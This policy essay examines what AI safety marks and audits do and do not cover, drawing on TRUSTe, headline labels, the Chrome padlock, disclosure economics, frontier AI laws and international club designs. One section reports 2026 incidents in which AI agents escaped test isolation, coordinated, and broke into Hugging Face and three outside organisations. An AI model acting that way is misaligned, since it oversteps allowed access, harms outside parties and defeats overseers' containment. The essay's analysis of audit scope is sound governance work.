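Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This may be because TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman found a weaker but still statistically significant association.

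Part of the gap arose because TRUSTe's seal covered less than visitors cared about. Its rules were mainly about a site's privacy policy and set no limit on how much email a site sent or what its downloads did. An address entered at Maxmoolah.com, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses on, so it may have met TRUSTe's rules. A visitor who took the seal as a sign of an honest business misunderstood what it covered.

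TRUSTe also did little to police its members. It relied largely on members' self-assessments and on complaints from users, and it had withdrawn two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements can be consistent with Edelman's finding, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than the average site that never applied.

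The BBBOnLine seal came from the Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance. The stricter check was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

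A buyer's expertise doesn't change which firms obtain a mark, so this result is a warning to hospitals and regulators as much as to shoppers. Experts can protect themselves if they take the time to read the requirements. The closest parallel in AI would be a cheap certificate that thousands of small deployers can get by describing their own procedures. The comparison is weaker for the few frontier developers that journalists and rivals watch closely.

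### How leading firms lend their reputation to the rest

According to Edelman, a group of trustworthy companies founded TRUSTe because they preferred private certificates to threatened regulation by the Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Firms with more controversial practices joined later and benefited from a reputation others had built. Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He had no tests from the 1990s, so he judged early members by their later behaviour.

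In July 1999, the FTC endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, citing TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. TRUSTe had 430 members in May 1999 and fewer than 1,500 in January 2000, a tiny part of the web. This shows that a regulator can give weight to certificates that most firms don't have, though it doesn't prove that the FTC thought the whole web was verified.

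The third error is easy to make because the leaders account for most use. Suppose a country has 200 developers. The ten largest are verified and have 75% of users, and 95% of their systems are safe. Of the systems made by the other 190, 60% are safe. A randomly chosen user then has an 86% chance of using a safe system (0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 60%). A school that buys from one of the 190 has only a 60% chance of getting one, and the leaders' audits do not raise it.

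Expertise only partly protects readers from misjudging what a safety mark leaves out, because even a regulator may not have a full list of developers. Anyone who states that the six largest developers have auditors should therefore also say how many other developers sell in the same market, or that nobody has counted them.

### Headlines that carry no warning

Psychologists have measured the second error with news headlines. Facebook began attaching warnings to some false stories after the 2016 American election. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether these warnings made the stories without them more believable.

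In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited through an online work platform each saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. For a randomly chosen group, six of the false ones carried the line "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the warning.

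The second experiment used a large red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw no stamps. A second saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The table shows the proportion of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
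|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

Stamping some false headlines with a warning made people more willing to share the false headlines left unstamped, so warnings can do net harm if fact-checkers catch too few. In the table, a stamp reduces sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, while each unstamped false headline gains 6.4, so the warnings break even when about 32% of false headlines carry a stamp. Pennycook and colleagues also estimate about a third, but they add that the effect might be smaller if people believed that most headlines were unchecked.

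Participants in the second group had been told that an unstamped headline was either unchecked or found to be true, but 38.3% said afterwards that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. In the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps, 16.0% said so.

It was reasonable in this experiment to believe unstamped headlines somewhat more. Each person in the second group saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones were stamped. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, so the chance that an unstamped headline was true rose from 50% to 80%. The increase was this large because fact-checkers had covered most of the false headlines.

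AI audits cover far less. In the earlier example with 200 examined systems, suppose the regulator publishes only the names of the 80 that failed. The chance that any unlisted system is safe then rises from 70% to 72%. A clinic that treats every unlisted system as cleared makes a much larger mistake than the participants did.

When the experiment also put stamps on true headlines, people became slightly less willing to share unstamped ones than they were with no stamps. A scheme that only awards marks for passing should therefore cause less of the second error than one that only publishes failures. However, recalls, lawsuits and press reports about dangerous AI systems work like "FALSE" stamps, and no certification scheme controls them.

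It is unclear how much of this applies to professionals. Participants judged political headlines in a few seconds, and their sharing decisions were hypothetical. A purchasing officer has weeks to choose a system and can ask the seller whether anyone has examined it. A regulator who knows how many systems have been examined can do the calculation above, but without that number an expert also has to guess.

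### Labels on AI-generated content

Readers can also infer too much from labels that identify text as AI-generated. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans. This effect was a third as large as that of labeling headlines as false. Many participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole article without supervision, which was not stated on the label.

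People can also believe a label without it changing how much the content persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift.

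Both experiments concern where a text came from, whereas a safety mark shows the result of a test. They are still a reason to ask, when trying out a mark, both what people think it means and what they would do because of it. A hospital buyer might understand that a certificate excludes children's doses and still buy the system for a children's ward because it is the only certified one on the market.

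### Why Chrome removed the padlock

For years, browsers showed a padlock next to a site's address to signal an encrypted HTTPS connection, and a fraudster's site could have one too.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the browser's padlock icon meant. Only 11% chose connection security alone. Another 59% expected connection security along with other protection, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from fake sites. About half thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data. British users seem to do no better. Carroll reports in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* that 5% of UK adults understand the icon.

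Everyone in the survey also saw the same unfamiliar but legitimate online shop, with a padlock, a neutral settings symbol or no icon beside the address. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% with the neutral symbol and 50% with no icon.

Almost the whole drop came from people who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgment.

| Would probably continue with the order | Padlock shown | No icon |
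|---|---|---|
| People who mentioned the padlock or its absence | 89% | 17% |
| People who did not | 63% | 61% |

The table suggests that a mark can have a very large effect on people who look for it and hardly any on the rest. The people who mentioned the padlock in the two columns are not quite comparable, though, since 44% noticed it when it was there and only about a quarter noticed when it was missing. Among those who mentioned it, 88% of those who misunderstood its meaning found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

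Explaining the padlock in words did not fully solve the problem. When participants then saw a panel stating that the connection was secure, more of them were willing to continue with the order. This was sensible for anyone who had worried about the connection, but the panel gave no information about whether the shop would deliver the goods. Even a precise statement of what somebody checked can reassure people about things nobody checked, so a mark also needs to state what those things are.

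Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced in May 2023 that Chrome would drop the padlock. Google had already tested a neutral symbol, because its research showed that users took the lock to mean a site was trustworthy when only the connection was secure. According to Thurrott, Google also noted that the FBI and other organisations were advising people that the lock did not indicate a safe website. From September 2023, Chrome on computers and Android phones replaced the padlock with two small sliders, like those used for settings. Helme's *It's been a really long time coming* quotes Google's reasons for choosing this icon, including that it doesn't imply "trustworthy" and looks more clickable. On iPhones, the padlock was removed without a replacement.

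By then, nearly all pages opened in Chrome were encrypted, so the padlock hardly helped people tell sites apart. Removing it much earlier would have been harder, because honest shops would have lost customers who looked for it. An AI mark that people misread will be just as hard to withdraw, which is a good reason to test how people understand it before any firm displays it.

The survey's participants were ordinary users making an imaginary purchase, and a survey about security probably made them pay more attention to the icon than they normally would. A hospital's purchasing team can read the certificate behind a mark, but its patients and nurses see only the symbol on the screen. They may trust the system with questions nobody tested it on, even if the hospital itself uses it correctly.

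### Does silence give unverified firms away?

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that firms will disclose their quality without any public list or legal duty, because buyers treat silence as bad news. If they are right, a verification standard should spread by itself.

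Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers can't see a score unless the developer publishes it, and they pay more for a safer system. If all five are silent, buyers assume the average, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that the silent ones average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, and buyers can infer its score.

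The argument holds only if publishing costs little, firms can't lie, buyers know each firm has a score to publish, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a firm doesn't publish it. Verification keeps firms from lying, but the other conditions often fail in AI.

If an audit costs as much as 1.2 points of safety are worth to a developer, the developer scoring 5 still publishes, and then so does the one scoring 4. The remaining three average 2, so the developer scoring 3 would gain only one point by publishing, less than the audit costs. It stays silent along with the two worse developers, and even perfectly rational buyers can't tell the three apart.

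Buyers also often don't know whether a developer has a result to publish. When auditors are fully booked, a good developer may have published nothing because it is still waiting for an audit, and a bad one can use the same excuse. Publishing the auditors' waiting list would remove that excuse.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusion when the other conditions hold. In each round of their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or stayed silent. Showing it cost nothing, and the sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

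Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld a number, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders were right, on average, about how receivers would react, so they had good reason to withhold bad numbers.

For example, if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.2, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. The silent senders then average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by 0.7. The error persists until receivers find out how wrong they were.

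Expert buyers might do better because they get feedback. A hospital group that has used ten chatbots soon learns which suppliers' chatbots give wrong doses, and it may come to distrust suppliers that publish no results. Neither buyers nor regulators get this kind of feedback on rare disasters. A regulator that has never seen a stolen model used to make a weapon can't learn from experience what it means when a developer says nothing about security.

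The padlock survey partly supports the economists. People who noticed the missing padlock treated its absence as bad news, even though the shop was legitimate. About three-quarters of respondents didn't mention it. The headline experiment showed a weaker reaction in the same direction, with unstamped false headlines falling from 29.8% to 26.9% once both kinds of stamp were in use.

The argument therefore probably works best for large buyers choosing between a few well-known developers, where somebody is paid to ask for the missing audit. It is much less convincing for a parent choosing a homework app. A VoxEU commentary on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For AI, they could simply require shops and app stores to print "not examined" where the mark would otherwise appear.

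### The break-ins of 2026 and the limits of a product audit

Several incidents in 2026 show how much a safety mark can leave out, even when it is true and carefully worded. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 joined the attack.

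At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Incidents at Meta and Google occurred in tests run by a single contractor.

OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside evaluators. Someone who knew only that could easily have assumed the evaluators also oversaw the companies' own tests.

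Suppose each company had held a certificate for its public chatbot, based on a few weeks of asking the released version questions. The table compares what that check and an audit of the whole company would each have covered.

| Feature of the incidents | Audit of the released product | Audit of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| The models were under test, not serving customers | Not covered | Covered if the audit includes internal use |
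| Hundreds of agents acted together | Covered only if the auditor runs many agents at once | Covered if the auditor examines large internal tests |
| The test environment let agents reach outside systems | Not covered | Covered if the auditor inspects network settings and logs |
| A contractor ran the test | Not covered | Covered only if the audit extends to contractors |

The chatbot certificates could have been correct before, during and after the break-ins, because filters that stop customers from getting hacking advice don't restrict an agent that the developer has told to hack a practice target.

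For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits cover internal use, information security and the way a company makes safety decisions. They point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The report from a wider audit would at least have stated whether anyone had looked at the test environments. The audit still might not have prevented the break-ins, since an AAL-2 auditor, for example, could have sampled a different test.

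Two developers can hold certificates from different auditors and still depend on the same contractor to keep their tests contained. Auditors should state on a certificate if it does not cover contractors, and an auditor who finds a fault at a shared contractor should be free to warn that contractor's other clients.

### A model wording

A mark for an invented hospital chatbot could read as follows.

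| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System and version | DoseHelp 3.1, hospital edition, with its standard filters on. This mark applies to no other version. |
| What the auditor checked | From 1 to 19 March 2027, the auditor asked 2,000 questions about adult doses of 300 common medicines. Six answers gave a wrong dose. |
| Who checked it | Example Auditors. The developer paid a fixed fee and did not choose the questions. |
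| What the auditor took on trust | The developer's statement that every hospital receives the version tested. |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, or as soon as the developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters. The public register shows the current status. |
| What nobody checked | Doses for children, rare medicines, deliberate misuse, theft of the model, the developer's other systems, and tests that the developer or its contractors run on unreleased models. |
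| Other systems | Of 1,000 systems in the register, 120 have passed, 80 have failed and 800 have not been examined. This mark tells you nothing about them. |

The expiry needs the second condition because AI systems change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A printed certificate can't show that a finding has lapsed, so the mark should link to a register that the auditor can update the same day.

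The list of exclusions can't name everything, and people wouldn't read a list of forty items. It should begin with what readers are most likely to wrongly assume the mark covers. For a hospital chatbot this is probably children's doses, and for a coding agent it might be how the agent behaves with access to a live network. On a small screen, the mark could be cut to "Adult doses checked, valid to September 2027. Nothing else checked." The symbol next to it should be as dull as possible, because a shield or a green tick would lead readers to make the same guesses as they did with the padlock.

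The register should give a reason for every system that has no mark. "Failed", "withdrawn", "refused an audit", "waiting for an auditor" and "never asked" mean very different things to a buyer, and grouping them together would penalize a small developer for the shortage of auditors. The register should also publish passes, failures and unexamined systems at the same time, because a list of failures alone would make the other systems look as if they had passed.

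A health authority could make its register complete by requiring every hospital to report the AI it uses on patients. A global register should carry a warning that many systems are missing from it.

Before issuing the first mark, the issuer should show a draft to several hundred people from each group that will rely on it, such as nurses, patients and purchasing officers. It could give them ten statements about the system and ask which the mark supports, then ask what they would assume about a similar system without a mark. If most nurses wrongly believe the mark covers children's doses, the issuer should reword the mark or have the auditor test children's doses too.

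## Deal with firms that stay outside

A register that gives the reason for every missing mark also helps a regulator decide what to do next. A grant can bring in a firm that can't afford an audit, but it is wasted on a firm that profits from avoiding audits.

| Why the firm stays outside | How to recognise it | What is likely to work | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't afford the audit | It accepts a free one | A subsidy, a lighter check or a shared service | Fining it |
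| It gains from avoiding the audit | It refuses even a free one | A legal duty, or the loss of customers and suppliers | Inviting it again |
| It rejects the standard | It names the clause it objects to and accepts a different check | Changing the clause, or accepting an equivalent check | Treating it as reckless |
| It lies outside the jurisdiction | It has no staff or assets in the country | Conditions on market entry, cloud services or chips | Imposing fines that nobody can collect |

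Firms don't always give their real reason for staying outside, and "too expensive" is the most respectable one. A regulator can test their reasons by making offers. Suppose it offers 30 non-adopters a free audit and 18 accept. Of the other 12, four agree to an audit under a foreign standard. The last eight aren't held back by cost or by a preference for another standard. If five of them have local offices, a law can reach those five, and the regulator needs pressure from abroad for only three of the original 30.

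### What the laws require, and when

Illinois has gone furthest in making voluntary outside audits mandatory. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

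From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. From 1 January 2028, it must also follow a published plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. Lawmakers originally planned to start in 2027, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

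The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own plan. It doesn't have to judge whether the plan makes the models safe, and a developer could fully follow a weak one.

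New York's RAISE Act uses the same size thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The act requires published safety plans but no annual audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), three states have such laws (California, New York and Illinois), and only Illinois requires an annual audit.

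The EU's AI Act is taking effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed in August. The deadline for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, was postponed to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

The fifth entry in the table, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill. It was introduced in Congress in July 2026 and would require annual audits across the United States.

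| Law | Who has the main duties | Start | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | The same | Filing in 2027, audits in 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Some for the most capable models, through the code of practice | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
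| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Developers and deployers, whatever their size | December 2027 or August 2028 | Often self-assessment; testing bodies for many products | The same for most duties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Audits one year after enactment | Annual audit; continuous assessment for the largest | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |

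The Illinois penalty is low for companies of this size. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that expected a 50% chance of being caught would pay less, on average, by skipping its first audit. It may still comply for fear of publicity or lawsuits. Under the federal bill, a developer that went a year without a required audit could owe $365 million.

### The federal bill counts spending as well as revenue

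A revenue threshold misses companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to correct this by defining a large frontier developer as one that, over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A very large developer would also need a licensed verification organisation to continuously assess whether its precautions are adequate.

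The table applies both laws to five invented developers. The first four have each trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

| Revenue and AI spending | Audit under SB 315? | Audit under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion a year; $12 billion spent in three years | Yes | Yes, plus continuous assessment |
| $600 million a year; $400 million spent in three years | Yes | No |
| $30 million a year; $3 billion spent in three years | No | Yes |
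| No revenue; $3 billion spent in three years | No | No |
| $600 million a year; largest model below 10²⁶ operations | No | No |

The fourth developer is the most worrying because it could be a company that builds a very capable model and uses it only internally. The fifth may become more common as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. The bill would let the responsible official raise its thresholds but not lower them, so this gap could only grow unless Congress acted again.

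The bill's future is uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

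The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on audits, transparency and incident reports, and it names SB 315 among its targets, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed a rewrite that would let stricter state laws survive, though she has not published the full text.

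Companies would prefer a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued that uneven rules cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under a compromise in Illinois's SB 315, the state can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own rules if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. This avoids duplicate work and still lets the state require more when the federal law is weaker.

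### Whom the laws add to the count

Fourteen companies have promised some outside evaluation by signing the White House accord or the Paris Call. SB 315 would probably turn that promise into a legal duty for Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It could also cover Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as Amazon, which signed neither agreement. All three exceed the bill's revenue threshold, so whether the bill covers them depends on whether they have trained a large enough model themselves.

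Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia are probably too small to be covered, while Cohere and Mistral AI could be covered as they grow. New York's law would cover the same companies without adding an audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act could also cover developers with little revenue and very high spending.

The AI Act covers more developers. Meta refused to sign the code of practice and xAI signed only one chapter, but both must still meet the act's duties for the models they offer in Europe. It is also the only one of these laws that covers many deployers, such as employers and banks. This will add less verification than one might expect from the number of firms covered, because the act lets many developers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

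It is harder to tell whether the state laws cover Chinese developers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent easily exceed $500 million in revenue, but outsiders can't tell which of their models exceed 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". The wording may well go that far, but Illinois would have great difficulty collecting a fine from a developer with no office, bank account or paying customers in the United States.

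None of the American laws requires an audit of someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model, or of a developer whose dangerous model needed little computing power. SB 315 also doesn't cover government laboratories, since it applies only to people and nongovernmental organisations.

### Why agreements between countries stay small

Where a law can't reach a developer, the developer's own government can usually regulate it, but that government may prefer to let other countries bear the cost of safety. Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental treaties, which no world government exists to enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would stay in such a treaty if each could leave whenever leaving was in its interest.

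In a simple case of his model, ten identical countries each choose a level of precaution q, which costs the country q²/2 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of q. A country acting alone picks q = 1 because, beyond that point, more precaution costs it more than it gains. A group of k countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member picks q = k.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
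|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

Every country would be far better off with ten members than with none. But a country that leaves a group of ten gets 81.5 instead of 50, and one that leaves a group of four gets 15.5 instead of 14. Countries gain by leaving until only three members remain, when a country gets 11.5 whether it leaves or stays. So the treaty settles at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

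Barrett shows that treaties can have many more members under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mainly when full cooperation would be little better than having no treaty. A treaty with many signatories may therefore require only what they would have done anyway.

Unlike in this model, a country that verifies its own developers also protects its own people from accidents, so it may do a good deal of verification even without a treaty. The model better fits measures such as delaying a release, where rivals gain the time that the country loses.

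### How a tariff changes the result

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) added a penalty for staying outside the club. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested this in a model with 15 regions, tariffs from zero to 10%, and carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 a tonne.

Without a tariff, no region stays in the club. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brings in all or nearly all of the 15 regions. At $100, the club is far from complete even with a 10% tariff. A club that requires more of its members therefore has to be able to withhold more from outsiders.

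The ten-country example gives the same result. Suppose each member imposes a loss of t on each outsider, at no cost to itself. A group of k then holds together if

t ≥ (k − 3) / 2

With t = 1, the club has five members, and with t = 2 it has seven. To keep all ten, t must be 3.5. A country that left would then lose 31.5 in trade with the other nine, which equals what it would otherwise gain by leaving (81.5 − 50).

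The argument depends heavily on the assumption that members lose nothing by imposing the penalty. This is roughly right in Nordhaus's model, because a small tariff can even benefit the country that charges it. But if a country withholds chips from outsiders, its own manufacturer loses the sale and will lobby against the rule. Outsiders could also retaliate, which Nordhaus leaves out of the main analysis.

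### Trade rules in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a penalty of this kind. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them. They also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty risked losing its suppliers and its customers.

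Members of the Montreal Protocol combined these penalties with help. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid their extra costs. China joined that year and India the next. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The penalties and the money came at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. It also helped that only a few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals and that they were developing substitutes.

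Two details of the treaty matter for AI. Members could trade with a non-member that obeyed the rules and reported its data, so countries were penalized for their conduct rather than for not signing. Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but dropped the idea as impractical because an inspector couldn't tell from the product how it was made. Software written with the help of an unverified model presents the same problem.

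Some producers violated even the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and later measurements showed that about half of the increase came from eastern China. Scientists could detect these emissions because the gas collects in the air, where anyone can measure it, but a secretly trained AI model leaves no such trace.

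### Certify countries, then restrict trade with the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government did this properly. International bodies that oversee aviation and combat money laundering already examine governments in a similar way.

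Certified countries would ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They would also stop selling uncertified countries AI inputs, such as specialised chips. A developer in an uncertified country would then have a reason to lobby its government for stricter rules, since its products couldn't enter the main markets until the government was certified.

The proposal needs far fewer international inspectors than a scheme that audits every firm abroad. But it penalises careful firms in badly run countries, and a certified country could still have a careless developer. Applying the Montreal rule for non-members that comply would help those careful firms, since a developer from an uncertified country could enter the market if it passed a full audit itself.

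A larger problem would arise if the United States stayed out, because the other countries would have to restrict trade with the home of most leading developers. Few of them could bear the economic loss. The proposal by Trager and colleagues also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into its armed forces.

### What could take the tariff's place

Europe and Illinois already use access to their markets as leverage. A developer that wants paying customers there must follow their rules no matter where it trains its models, and the AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The penalty is losing the market, which is severe for a company that sells to European banks but negligible for one that gives its model away or works for a foreign army.

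Cloud providers could ask for a certificate before renting out enough chips for a frontier training run, but the rule would also have to cover customers who rent chips abroad. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers rented restricted chips through data centres in other countries until the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November.

Chips give the strongest control because only a few companies make them and they can't be downloaded like software. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world, though someone who extracted its secret key could fake the response.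 Inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, but most of the technical methods need years of work.

Recent experience suggests that withholding chips is politically difficult. After long lobbying by Nvidia, the American government agreed in December 2025 to let it sell one advanced chip model to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Its conditions concerned national security, and there is no sign that any buyer had to accept a safety audit. Congress is now considering stricter limits. A permanent ban would remove chips as a reason to join a club, because firms could not get them by complying.

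All three controls fail once anyone can download a model's weights. The developer no longer controls who uses the model, and customs checks can't stop a file from crossing a border. Users still need hardware, so cloud providers and websites that host models can limit large-scale use, but they can't stop a small group with its own machines. If a model would be dangerous even in a small group's hands, the check has to come before release, and the audit has to test what the model does with its safeguards removed. Protection against theft matters for the same reason. Scher and Thiergart suggest security that keeps the weights from leaving a closely monitored data centre.

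### Measure leakage, then limit it

Leakage to firms that stay outside cancelled much of the benefit in the earlier example with ten developers. To measure it, climate economists divide the rise in outsiders' emissions that a policy causes by the fall in members' emissions. The same ratio works for AI. Suppose verified developers used to answer 10,000 dangerous hacking requests a month and now answer 2,000. Over the same period, unverified services go from 3,000 to 7,000. Some of that increase would have happened anyway. If their answers to requests that the standard doesn't cover grew by a third, the expected figure is 4,000, and the other 3,000 are leakage. The leakage rate is 3,000 / 8,000, or 37.5%, and the standard prevents 5,000 answers a month instead of 8,000. (These figures are invented.)

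Unverified services won't report such numbers, so a regulator needs substitutes. Police and security companies can record which model an attacker used. Websites that host models can publish download figures, and cloud providers can report how much computing power goes to each open model. A survey can show what people did after a verified model refused them. Company registers can show when a developer moves its training abroad or puts a model into a new subsidiary just below the threshold. Illinois's SB 315 guards against the use of subsidiaries by adding the revenue of affiliates.

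The remedy depends on who is leaving verified models, and many of those users have legitimate work. If a verified model refuses every question about software weaknesses, security engineers will move to an unverified one, and their business will help fund its development. Developers of verified models can keep these engineers by giving fuller access to users who prove their identity.

The best way to deal with developers that move abroad to save money is to regulate their customers. If every bank must use a verified model for credit decisions, the rule covers domestic and foreign models alike, so a developer gains nothing by moving. A carbon border tax works similarly, charging imports what local producers pay.

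Criminals respond to neither. Against them, a standard mostly buys defenders time, about four months if open models stay that far behind closed ones.

### Do leading firms use standards to shut out rivals?

Every tool that puts pressure on non-adopters can also hurt competitors. The commentary newsletter AI Central accuses the signatories of the White House accord of using it this way. It argues that the accord describes safety teams and board committees that the six companies already have, so if Congress turns it into law, open-weight developers and mid-sized firms will have to build them from nothing. According to the newsletter, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

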